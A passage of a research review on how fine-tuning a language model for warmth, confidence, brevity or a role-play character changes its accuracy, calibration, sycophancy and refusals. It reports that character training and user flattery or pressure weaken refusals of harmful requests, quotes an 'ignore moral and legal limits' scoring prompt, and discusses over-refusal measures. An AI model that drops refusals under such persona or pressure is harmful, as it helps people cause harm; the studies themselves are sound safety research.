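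Part of the TriviaQA loss may be measurement error, because the scoring required an exact match and a chatty paraphrase of the right answer could fail. An LLM judge graded the medical answers, so the halved medical score is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. One alternative prompt told the model to put accuracy first and to be warm only where that didn't lead it to agree with false claims or soften a refusal. With this prompt, Llama scored 80% on TruthfulQA and 47% on medical reasoning, both higher than with the unemotional prompt. It was also much less warm than under the Oxford instructions, with an empathy rating of 3.78 instead of 4.67. So moderate warmth need not reduce accuracy when the prompt puts accuracy first. It remains unclear whether a very warm model can be as accurate.

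The researchers also ran one preliminary experiment with reinforcement learning. A judge model rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for empathetic replies, with smaller reward terms for response quality and length. The empathy rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Scores for mathematics, TruthfulQA and safe replies stayed level, but TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points.

This pattern looks more selective than general forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than SFT does at the same performance on the new task. In their experiments, forgetting depended on how far the fine-tuned model's answers had moved from the original model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the new task. But the two losses come from only one run on one model, with no neutral-reward control, so they are weak evidence about warmth.

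*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* offers a partial comparison, using harmful requests and other models. It trained four small models on ShareGPT conversations in which GPT-4o had made the users blunter and more sceptical but left the answers unchanged. These models were safer than those trained on warm answers. Fine-tuning on ShareGPT answers therefore doesn't always weaken refusals, although the altered user messages prevent a clean comparison.

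In the same experiment, GPT-4o also rewrote the answers to these blunter users to be warm and calming, and all four models trained on those answers complied with fewer harmful requests than their originals did. Safety may depend more on what the warm examples teach about handling a difficult user than on how warm they sound.

### Two tests that say little about the Oxford result

Sycophancy is central to the Oxford result, but the test used here could hardly have detected an increase, because the models already chose the user's answer almost every time before any fine-tuning. The test has 900 multiple-choice questions about philosophy, politics and language research, each preceded by a profile of a user who states an opinion. The score is the share of answers that differ from the user's opinion. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 3.7%, the DeepSeek model 4.3% and Qwen 6.4%.

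The scores were already so close to zero that warmth could lower them almost no further, so finding no added sycophancy is only weak evidence that warmth doesn't cause it. The warm models differed from the controls by about eight answers or fewer out of 900. An improvement would have been easy to see, and adaptive training on the smaller dataset raised Llama's score to 9.6%. The questions also ask for opinions and mostly have no agreed answer, while the Oxford test counted cases in which a user's false belief led the model to a wrong answer.

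A second test, EmoFact, comes closer to the Oxford experiment with sad users. The researchers placed a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions. On medical reasoning, the original Llama scored 14 points lower with the emotional sentences, partly because it sometimes pointed the user to crisis support instead of answering. The warm Llama scored only 4 points lower. On TriviaQA, the original fell by 4 points and the warm model by 5.

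Warmth therefore didn't make Llama noticeably more sensitive to emotion here, whereas the Oxford team found it did. But the warm Llama in this test came from the smaller dataset, which included 500 medical reasoning questions. The researchers didn't run EmoFact on the models trained on warm ShareGPT conversations, which most resemble the Oxford ones.

### Why the Oxford control lost so little

Fine-tuning on ShareGPT did much less damage to the Oxford team's cold models than to these neutral controls. The two experiments differ in several respects:

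| | Cold control of Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral control of Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen-32b, Llama-70b, GPT-4o | Three models of about 8 billion parameters |
| Training data | 1,617 conversations | 15,870 conversations |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 (unknown for GPT-4o) | 0.00002 |
| Source of the answers | ChatGPT's answers, rewritten twice by GPT-4o | ChatGPT's answers, unchanged |
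| Questions | Free text | Many multiple-choice or exact-match questions |

Model size could explain a good part of the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues suggested that small models are easier to damage after their warm version of Llama-3.1-8B lost points on MMLU. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in both studies, and they never trained a cold version of it, so the two controls don't contradict each other on any single model.

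The amount of training is just as plausible a reason. The neutral controls were trained on about ten times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general capabilities from fine-tuning on a specialised subject. If that also holds for chat data, the control's losses are due more to these particular settings than to fine-tuning in general. A company that trains on 1,600 conversations at a low learning rate may see far less damage.

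Multiple-choice tests could make warmth look more harmful than it is, because warm models follow the format less reliably. They could also miss the behaviour that the Oxford team found, because a one-letter answer leaves no room to soften a correction. Answers to the mathematics questions here had to end with a bare number in a fixed format, which may help explain why a warm system prompt alone raised Llama's score so much, from 39% to 65%.

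A subtler problem is that the later study's control kept the older ChatGPT wording, while only the warm version went through a rewriting model. In the Oxford experiment, GPT-4o rewrote both the cold and the warm texts. The rewriting could have improved the later study's warm text in ways unrelated to tone, such as by clarifying a confused explanation. Some of the apparent benefit of warmth, including the 8 points on MASK, might come from that.

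### Training on another model's text

A different set of experiments suggests why the source of the training text matters. Researchers trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to ordinary chat questions. The trained models mostly kept their scores on MMLU and on an instruction-following test, but some became much worse at competition mathematics. Removing the mathematics questions from the training data made no difference.

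Qwen students also got worse after imitating Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are, so a weak teacher can't be the only cause. The researchers tentatively conclude that students do worse because they adopt an unfamiliar way of reasoning. For example, Qwen models normally lay out mathematics in formatted steps, but stopped after training on text from Llama-8B, which rarely formats its chat answers that way.

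The damage was also shallow. A little further training on the student's own earlier answers to general questions restored most of the lost performance. Starting a solution with some of the original model's text helped too.

The loss could even be confined to one context. The researchers labelled each training example "mode A" or "mode B" in the system prompt and used the other model's text only in mode B. After LoRA training, the student reasoned worse in mode B but as well as before in mode A. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the loss was still confined to mode B in the two Qwen students, but not in Llama-70B.

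One of their checks was a style-only fine-tune. Each model wrote answers while instructed to talk like a pirate, and was then trained on those answers without the instruction. This context distillation lowered scores little or not at all, except on the instruction-following test, which penalises pirate talk directly. An odd style alone therefore need not make a model worse at reasoning if the model wrote the training text itself. But the tests covered reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, not honesty or sycophancy, so a model that still reasons well after this training might nevertheless agree with a user's false belief.

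These results suggest an explanation other than distribution shift for the control's losses, because ChatGPT wrote all the ShareGPT answers. The evidence only partly supports this explanation. The DeepSeek model, which depends most on long reasoning, lost 27 points in mathematics, as expected if it had picked up ChatGPT's way of reasoning. But Qwen gained a point in mathematics, and the DeepSeek model also lost 14 points on trivia, which needs little reasoning. Both causes may have contributed.

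### The run that would settle it

Separating the effect of warmth from the other effects of fine-tuning would require the same model to write both versions of the training answers. Llama-8b and Llama-70b could each answer the same ShareGPT questions twice, once under a neutral instruction and once under a warm one, and then be trained separately on each set of their own answers with identical settings. Neither version would contain another model's text, and comparing the two sizes would test whether small models are more fragile. Adding the original ChatGPT answers as a third version would measure the harm from imitating another model.

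All the trained models should then answer the Oxford questions in free text, with and without the sad opening and the false belief. Any new errors the warm model made beyond those of the neutral one would be due to warmth. Each run would need to be repeated several times, since many of the differences in the table above are only a few points.

The scoring would also have to separate sympathy from agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people who read chatbot conversations tended to rate the more sycophantic ones as more empathetic, so general impressions could confuse the two. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores ten-turn conversations separately on whether the model's judgments follow the evidence under pressure and whether it acknowledges the user's feelings accurately. Suppose a user says that friends have humiliated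 him for believing the earth is flat. A reply that comforts him and still says the earth is round would do well on both scores, while one that comforts him by agreeing would fail the first.

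## Confidence, hedging and length

Two groups of researchers have trained models on versions of the same conversations written in warm and other tones. Such comparisons are much rarer for confident, cautious, wordy and brief styles. The closest to a direct test of a confident tone is a student project with a very small model. There are better tests of training a model to hedge. Most of the other evidence comes from prompting or from ordinary post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant and changes many things at once.

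### The same accuracy with and without hedges

Suppose the support company's chatbot answers 100 warranty questions and gets 70 right. Customers take a flat answer to mean 100% confidence and "possibly" to mean 50%. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The N answers are sorted into groups of similar confidence, and n_b is the number in group b. For each group one takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here are three chatbots with the same accuracy:

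| Chatbot | Flat answers (right) | "Possibly" answers (right) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative hedges | 50 (48) | 50 (22) | 5 points |
| Random hedges | 50 (35) | 50 (35) | 25 points |
| No hedges | 100 (70) | 0 | 30 points |

For the first chatbot, the sum is 0.5 × |0.96 − 1| + 0.5 × |0.44 − 0.5| = 0.05. Training it to sound sure would make it the same as the third chatbot. Its score on an accuracy test would not change, but customers would lose the warning on 28 of the 30 wrong answers. The same training would remove almost no useful information from the second chatbot's answers, because it hedged on right and wrong answers alike.

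A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. A chatbot that was right 70% of the time and said "I'm 70% sure" with every answer would have a calibration error of zero, but its users couldn't tell which answers to check.

### Calibration after ordinary post-training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models, which are plain text predictors, with the instruction-tuned assistants made from them. It tested them on MMLU and measured confidence as the probability a model gave to each option. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and calibration error by 13.1. The increase in calibration error ranged from 2 points for Llama-70B to 32 for the smallest Gemma. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points.

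The researchers also showed each model a candidate answer, placed in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Simple sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making models more confident in the user's answers.

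Errors a model makes with near certainty are the most worrying, since no confidence threshold would catch them. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 22,267 trivia questions and counted the wrong answers whose words had an average probability of at least 95%. Instruction-tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many of these answers as their base models, with the count for Qwen3-8B rising from 50 to 1,768. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points, which is far too little to explain the increase.

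When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors, so most of the change seems to be in the weights. The exact multiples are less certain than the direction, since Qwen3-8B's multiple with the chat format is 35 in the main comparison but 10 in the formatting test.

Users never see these probabilities, and a model's stated confidence can behave differently. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) tested three pairs on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Calibration measured from probabilities got worse in all nine comparisons, but calibration measured from the percentage the model stated improved in six.

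This improvement is less reassuring than it sounds, because tuning made Llama-3.1-8B state about 90% confidence on easy and hard questions alike. On easy science questions, its accuracy was 82.2% before and after tuning, while its stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. Calibration error fell because the base model's stated confidence had been far too low. But on the two harder sets, the tuned model's stated confidence was still about 91%, while its accuracy was 68% and 76%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence got worse too, probably because they asked about all four options, three of which are always wrong.

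A model may still represent its uncertainty internally after the training. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) located a direction for confidence in the activations of base models and found that shifting tuned models' activations along it still changed the confidence they stated. Some overconfidence may therefore be a failure to report this uncertainty.

People mostly rely on a model's wording to judge whether an answer is right, but the wording gives little warning of errors. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but the absence of a hedge was weak evidence that an answer was right, since 40% of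 unhedged answers were wrong.

Two features of the study probably make hedges look rarer than they are. The system prompt asked for concise answers, and hedges are easy to cut. The raters also grouped "likely" with plain statements, so some of the 75.3% may have contained a mild hedge.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a confident tone, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse requests and please raters. A narrower experiment, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and included a neutrally trained control. Despite the title, the rewarded model's calibration error on MMLU was only 0.6 points higher than the original model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

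### A confident tone in a very small model

For their Stanford course project, *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) trained a small Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) to prefer certain styles. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The students used a larger model to write the preferred answers in an authoritative, persuasive or sycophantic tone while trying to preserve the content.

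The authoritative model scored lowest of the three on both accuracy and calibration. Its accuracy score was 0.30, compared with 0.68 for the persuasive model, and its calibration score was 0.32, compared with 0.64. These scores are win rates, the share of the project's other models that each model beat, so they don't measure how many answers were wrong or how large the calibration errors were.

The project's results don't show that the confident tone caused the damage either. A model trained on the ordinary preference data had an even lower calibration score, 0.16, but it also trained for longer and under different settings, so it isn't a neutral control. The model was also small and each style had only one run, so the result only justifies a more careful experiment.

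### Training the hedges and leaving the answers alone

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) is an attempt to change how sure a model sounds without changing what it answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, build the training data from the model's own answers, in five steps:

1. Draw an answer from the model. They drew ten for each question.
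2. Split the answer into separate claims. They skipped this step in practice, because nearly all the answers contained just one.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in the claim as the share of its other answers to the question that don't contradict it.
4. Look up a matching hedge in a table based on studies of how people understand such words. For example, a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 becomes "likely".
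5. Put the hedge into the answer, either by having another model weave it into the sentence or by adding a phrase such as "It is likely" at the end.

Suppose seven of ten answers name Woody Allen as a film's director and the other three each name a different person. Each Allen answer agrees with six of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.67 and it becomes "It is likely that Woody Allen directed the film". Each of those three contradicts all nine others, so its confidence is zero and it gets the hedge "impossible".

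Allen's name still appears in seven of the ten. The procedure only adds hedges, so each name appears in the training data as often as the model produced it. A model that fit the data perfectly would therefore keep its old probabilities for each name, though, as with context distillation, this is guaranteed only on the training prompts.

The researchers trained on PopQA, a set of hard trivia questions, and scored how closely the hedges followed the model's confidence. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2, woven-in hedges raised the score from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the original model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. The gain carried over to two other trivia sets.

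The answers changed little after training. Accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 3.6 points across the three sets. The spread of answers changed only slightly more after training than it did between two batches from the untouched model.

Their accuracy check was lenient, however. It looked for the right name anywhere in the reply, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed the film" would count as correct for a film he directed. The trained OLMo2 used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its PopQA answers. The result shows that training hardly changed which names the model mentions, but it is less clear whether the model still answers the question. Someone who asks who directed a film might prefer "I don't know" to a reply that only names someone who almost certainly didn't.

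The separation held less well in a later test. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) applied FUT to other models as a baseline for their own competing method and measured ten tasks. Accuracy stayed at 31% for Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 55% to 38% for Qwen3-8B. They say hedging improved mostly on questions like those in the training data, although Qwen's score on PopQA itself rose only from 0.53 to 0.57.

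Qwen's 17-point loss has at least two possible causes besides the hedges. The LLM judge that scored accuracy in this test may have marked a correct name as wrong when it appeared inside a denial. The training answers were also very short, which could have hurt tasks that need reasoning. A control trained on the same sampled answers without hedges would separate the effect of the hedges from that of short answers, but neither group reports one.

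FUT also can't correct a model that is consistently wrong. Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers for each near-certain error of the tuned models, and in 68% of cases the same false answer came up repeatedly. FUT would label many of those answers "certain".

### Rewards for sounding sure

Reinforcement learning often uses a reward model, which is trained on preferences between answers and then scores new ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five ranked blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, although a sensible scorer would prefer the hedged ones because they at least warn the reader. When the hedge was added to the right answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

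Training can turn this preference into a habit. Suppose the support chatbot writes "It's probably the battery" and "It's the battery" in reply to the same complaint. If the second reply always scores higher, even when something else is at fault, training will remove "probably" from all the chatbot's answers, including the uncertain ones. If the reward model also gives longer replies higher scores, a confident reply with three extra sentences of detail will score higher still. The chatbot would then learn to sound confident and write longer replies, though its developer had asked for neither.

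How often the two go together depends on the reward model. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on correct answers to school mathematics problems, using a version of each answer of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477. An older reward model was much better at choosing the correct answer when that answer was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Training with reward models biased in this way would tend to make a language model brief and confident.

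Fein and colleagues measured the scores but did not train chatbots with them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites a study that found a bias towards high-certainty answers in both a reward model and a model trained with DPO. This finding suggests that the preference carries over to trained chatbots.

### Brevity

The clearest evidence on brevity comes from prompting. Phare, a set of tests built by the company Giskard, includes questions with a false premise, such as which country will send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models these questions with either a neutral system prompt or one asking for a short answer. Asking for brevity made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting the misinformation, by up to 20%.

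In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) attributes the drop to the length of a good rebuttal, because a model needs room to say that the premise is false and why, while naming a country takes one word. This is plausible but untested, and a rebuttal can also be short, such as "There is no such plan." The six models without a significant drop may have given short rebuttals like this, or may not have shortened their answers much. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' answers by 60% but small models' by only 15%.

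Training can also shorten answers, sometimes by accident. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three models on 9,600 factual questions with answers of about 30 tokens. The typical reply to a general instruction shrank from 190 words to 20, and one model answered a request for a letter with a single sentence. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require a written answer. The models mostly kept their knowledge, though, since their scores fell by no more than three points on MMLU, which was scored from the probabilities they gave the answer options.

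The fine-tuning data taught new facts as well as a style, and the comparison lacks a model trained on the same facts in longer answers. Training for brevity also doesn't always do such harm. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) selected training data to make image-and-text models more concise, and they remained competitive with other models of similar answer length. Refusals accounted for at most 1.8% of the shortening.

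### Elaboration

A longer answer can be more likely to contain an error even when each of its claims is more reliable, because it makes more claims. If errors are independent, an answer with 12 claims, each 95% likely to be right, has a 46% chance of containing at least one error, while an answer with two claims, each 90% likely to be right, has a 19% chance.

The choice of measure can therefore reverse a result. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) prompted a model for concise and verbose answers based on supplied documents, and a judge scored how well the documents supported them. Concise answers scored 0.82 and verbose ones 0.64, but adjusting for length changed the scores to 0.71 and 0.82, respectively. The adjusted scores depend heavily on the assumed relation between length and score, because there were 50 answers per style and the concise ones averaged 40 words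 while the verbose ones averaged 249. Adjusting for length changed little in the Oxford warmth experiment.

Two training experiments link longer answers to made-up facts, although neither was designed to teach a wordy style. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) rewarded a model for meeting a checklist of criteria. Its score on the target benchmark rose from 22.8 to 24.6, but its answers became much longer, and it failed about 2% more often on criteria about not making things up. A penalty on long reasoning then cut the score to 20.9, below its starting point. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), reinforcement learning scored by a general LLM judge increased the rate of made-up facts in long answers. Both rewards covered more than length, so neither experiment isolates the effect of longer answers.

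Running that test would require making the training answers longer without adding false content, and rewriting models are poor at this. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had several models rewrite doctors' messages to patients to sound more empathetic. When the original message was under 200 characters, the rewrites contained 45% to 90% more facts than the doctor had written. At least 90% of the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's rewrites were grounded in the original, but for short messages Mistral's figure was only 65%. If the support company used a model like that to expand its curt replies, the chatbot's training data could include invented warranty terms.

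## Role-play characters and the refusal of harmful requests

The support company might give its chatbot not just a friendly tone but a character, such as a grumpy old repairman. A character's voice is a style, but characters also have values, and some characters' values are terrible. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 copies of a model to play one character each. On average, the copies refused far fewer harmful requests than the original.

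### Ninety-five characters

The training data came from RoleBench, a collection of about 168,000 examples for 95 English-language characters and five Chinese ones. Its makers wrote a profile of each character and had a language model produce answers in the character's voice. Some examples answer general instructions, and others answer questions about the character's own life and knowledge. The training therefore teaches the model facts about the character as well as a style.

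Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on each character and gave every resulting model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. GPT-4o judged whether each answer explicitly rejected the request. The original model refused 98.46% of the requests (all but 8), and the character models refused 74.78% on average (all but about 131).

The loss depended heavily on the character. The model playing Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one playing Gaston, the vain hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The models playing Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%. These percentages don't match whole numbers of AdvBench requests, so they probably come from BeaverTails, another test in the study. The original model refused 91.4% of the BeaverTails requests, so the model playing Queen Catherine may have lost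 nothing.

A model can answer safely without refusing. When a user asked what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink, the Gaston model treated the question as a joke. The original model didn't refuse either, but it explained the danger and urged the user to get medical help. A judge that checks only for explicit refusals could give both answers the same score, although the Gaston model's answer is much worse.

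The researchers repeated the experiment with ten of the characters on three 2024 models of at most 9 billion parameters. The refusal rate on AdvBench fell by 22 percentage points for Llama, 11 for Qwen2.5 and 6 for Gemma 2. No later study seems to have replicated the work on newer or larger models, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is unknown.

### What safety-aware training recovered

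Zhao and colleagues also developed a remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT). It begins by looking for training answers that are likely to weaken refusals. For each prompt x and answer y, it computes two scores with the original model:

s_role = log [ p_role(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

s_unsafe = log [ p_unsafe(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

Here p₀ is the probability of the answer without a system prompt, and p_role is its probability when the system prompt contains the character's profile. For p_unsafe, the prompt also tells the model to ignore moral and legal limits. SaRFT flags the example if s_unsafe is higher than s_role. Since p₀ is the same in both, it cancels out, and the test is whether the unsafe instructions make the answer more probable. The method flagged 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's.

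The model then trains on all the examples, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities on the flagged ones. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which context distillation also uses.

The next table gives averages over ten characters for Llama-3-8B with all its weights trained. The harmful requests come from AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The character score measures how much answers overlap with reference answers.

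| Training | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks refused | Character score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 78.8% | 21.5 |
| Ordinary role-play training | 73.0% | 46.1% | 26.6 |
| A few safety examples added | 76.7% | 50.5% | 27.1 |
| Penalty on randomly chosen examples | 82.9% | 46.4% | 25.6 |
| SaRFT (penalty on flagged examples) | 87.1% | 62.5% | 26.9 |

SaRFT recovered about two thirds of the lost refusals on harmful requests and half of those on jailbreaks, without making the model worse at playing its character. With LoRA, which did less damage to Llama, it recovered 87% of the lost refusals on harmful requests.

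### The character, the missing refusals or the fine-tuning

The differences between characters are the best evidence that a character's own traits matter. All the Llama models started from the same weights and went through the same kind of training, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the 70-point gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine. But a villain's lines may contain harmful content as well as a villainous style. The result would then be closer to emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples, than to a side effect of style. Likeable characters can also cause problems. The model playing Po, the good-natured hero of *Kung Fu Panda* who appears in the paper's title, used his playful tone to justify harmful actions.

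A well-chosen character may strengthen refusals. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, invented an honest, kind and polite person and had a model answer about 600 questions on personality and values as that person. They turned the answers into varied scenarios, added a small number of refusals, and trained other models on the result. These models generally resisted unfamiliar attacks better and refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusals in the usual way. Because the data included some refusals, the improvement can't be attributed to the character alone.

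A second possible cause is a lack of refusals in the training data. A model that sees more than a thousand examples of a character answering whatever people ask may learn that the character never declines. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether their training answers included refusals, but they tested a method that adds a few safety examples. With this method, Llama's refusals of harmful requests rose by only 4 points and Qwen's by 1, while Gemma's fell by 4. This suggests that missing refusals aren't the whole explanation, though more examples, or examples in the character's voice, might have helped more.

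The closest later work is the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), in which Kuaishou GameMind Lab trained Qwen3 models to play characters in a game. In the training conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters and another model played the users, who sometimes sent adversarial messages. Role-play training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's refusal score against adversarial users from 42 to 74 out of 100, but halved its score on a general test of tool use.

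This result suggests that role-play training doesn't have to weaken refusals if the data include a character handling hostile users. However, the test resembled the training conversations, and the lab didn't report results for a model trained without the hostile users, so it is unclear how much including them helped.

The warmth experiment also suggests that including refusals in the training data helps a model keep refusing harmful requests. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept refusals in their training set, and their warm models refused nearly as many AdvBench requests as before. The AdvBench refusal rate of Zhao and colleagues' Llama models fell from 98.5% to 87.8%, even with LoRA, which Ibrahim and colleagues also used for their Llama models. But the role-play training used a learning rate ten times as high, and four of its ten characters were villains or otherwise mostly negative,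 so the comparison can't establish that the refusals in the data made the difference.

Fine-tuning itself could also weaken refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Safety Offset Learning* that training on harmless requests and answers can do this under some conditions. Testing this explanation for role-play would require a control model trained on plain answers to the same questions, which Zhao and colleagues didn't train.

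The nearest substitute is the penalty on randomly chosen examples, which recovered 10 of the 22 points lost on harmful requests, while SaRFT's careful selection recovered 14. Much of the benefit therefore came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour on any examples, as one would expect if general drift caused part of the loss. But the random penalty also lowered the character score slightly, so some of its benefit may come from weakening the character.

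### Personas assigned by a prompt

Fine-tuning can't explain a change in refusals when the character comes only from the system prompt. Zhao and colleagues didn't report how often the original Llama refused with only a character's profile in its prompt. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) compared refusals with and without a persona in the prompt, using eight characters, including Gaston and Queen Catherine. It tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

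Each model held conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from start to end, and asked the same test questions at each point. The safety questions came from XSTest, which mixes harmful requests, such as how to kill a neighbour, with harmless ones that look similar, such as how to kill a Python script.

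At the start, models with a persona complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. For example, when asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini playing the teenager Juno MacGuff declined to give out people's addresses, while Gemini without a persona answered that she lives in Mickey's Toontown.

The personas faded as the conversations went on, and the models refused more harmful requests, approaching the level of models without a persona. Refusals of harmless requests rose further in the interviews but fell in the practical conversations. The researchers suggest that a growing conversation dilutes the persona prompt. A fine-tuned character doesn't depend on such a prompt, so its refusals might not recover in the same way.

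The effect at the start may not come entirely from the characters' traits, because the persona prompt also told the models to respond thoughtfully to the user's questions and never to step out of character. The compliance rate also includes some harmless answers, because the scoring rule counted every answer without an explicit refusal as compliance. For example, when a user asked how to snipe a politician, a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott, the hapless boss from *The Office*, answered as if the question were about exposing the politician's failings.

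### Why one refusal rate is not enough

Suppose the support chatbot refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones. When it plays a grumpy repairman, it refuses 80 of the harmful requests and 15 of the harmless ones. Its overall refusal rate is the same in both cases, at 95 of 200 requests. But the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests has shrunk from 85 to 65 percentage points, so it has become worse at telling them apart. If it had only become more cautious, both rates would have risen.

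Measuring only the refusal of harmful requests can be just as misleading, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, so some of the refusals that SaRFT recovered could have come with more refusals of ordinary questions. A company that adopted the method would need to check whether its repairman character still answers harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process.

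### Sycophancy and refusal at the same checkpoints

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether a model that is eager to please is also more willing to help with harmful requests. They measured both behaviours in the same saved copies of three Qwen3.5 models. They trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones. The sycophantic answers approved of things like bad plans and false beliefs, so this was not a style-only fine-tune.

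To vary the model's sycophancy without changing the data, the researchers added a direction linked to sycophancy to its activations during training. Because the direction already supplied sycophancy, training put less of it into the weights, and the model was less sycophantic once they removed the direction. Subtracting the direction during training made the model more sycophantic afterward.

In the largest model, a modest dose cut the share of sycophantic answers from 86% to 33%, but refusals of harmful requests rose only from 80% to 82%. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7. Making the models more sycophantic also had little consistent effect on refusals. This separation is more surprising because 57 of the 400 prompts in the sycophancy test were themselves harmful requests, which should have made the two measures move together.

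Refusals and sycophancy can still improve together. A stronger dose raised the smallest model's refusals from 42% to 76% and made it less sycophantic. However, random directions sometimes improved refusals as much as the chosen one, so better refusals may not result from lower sycophancy. Developers therefore need to measure both behaviours.

The link was clearer when users put pressure on the model. Wang and colleagues added a few sentences to the same 296 harmful requests, expressing praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and urging the model to answer. This table shows the refusal rates before and after the sycophancy training, without the added direction:

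| Model | Plain request: before | Plain request: after | With pressure: before | With pressure: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 41.9% | 41.9% | 65.2% | 57.4% |
| 9B | 87.2% | 78.4% | 90.9% | 65.5% |
| 35B | 88.9% | 80.4% | 91.9% | 64.2% |

In the two larger models, refusals fell by about 9 points on plain requests but by more than 25 under pressure. The experiment had no comparison model trained on independent-minded answers to the same prompts, so fine-tuning itself may account for part of the loss. Training with the added direction recovered more than half of the loss under pressure in the 9B model and about 95% in the 35B model, although the researchers describe the settings that produced this result as exploratory.

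The Oxford team didn't test refusals under this kind of pressure, so we don't know what the warm models would do if a user praised their kindness and then called a refusal a betrayal.

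## Two personality changes in ChatGPT and what spread from them

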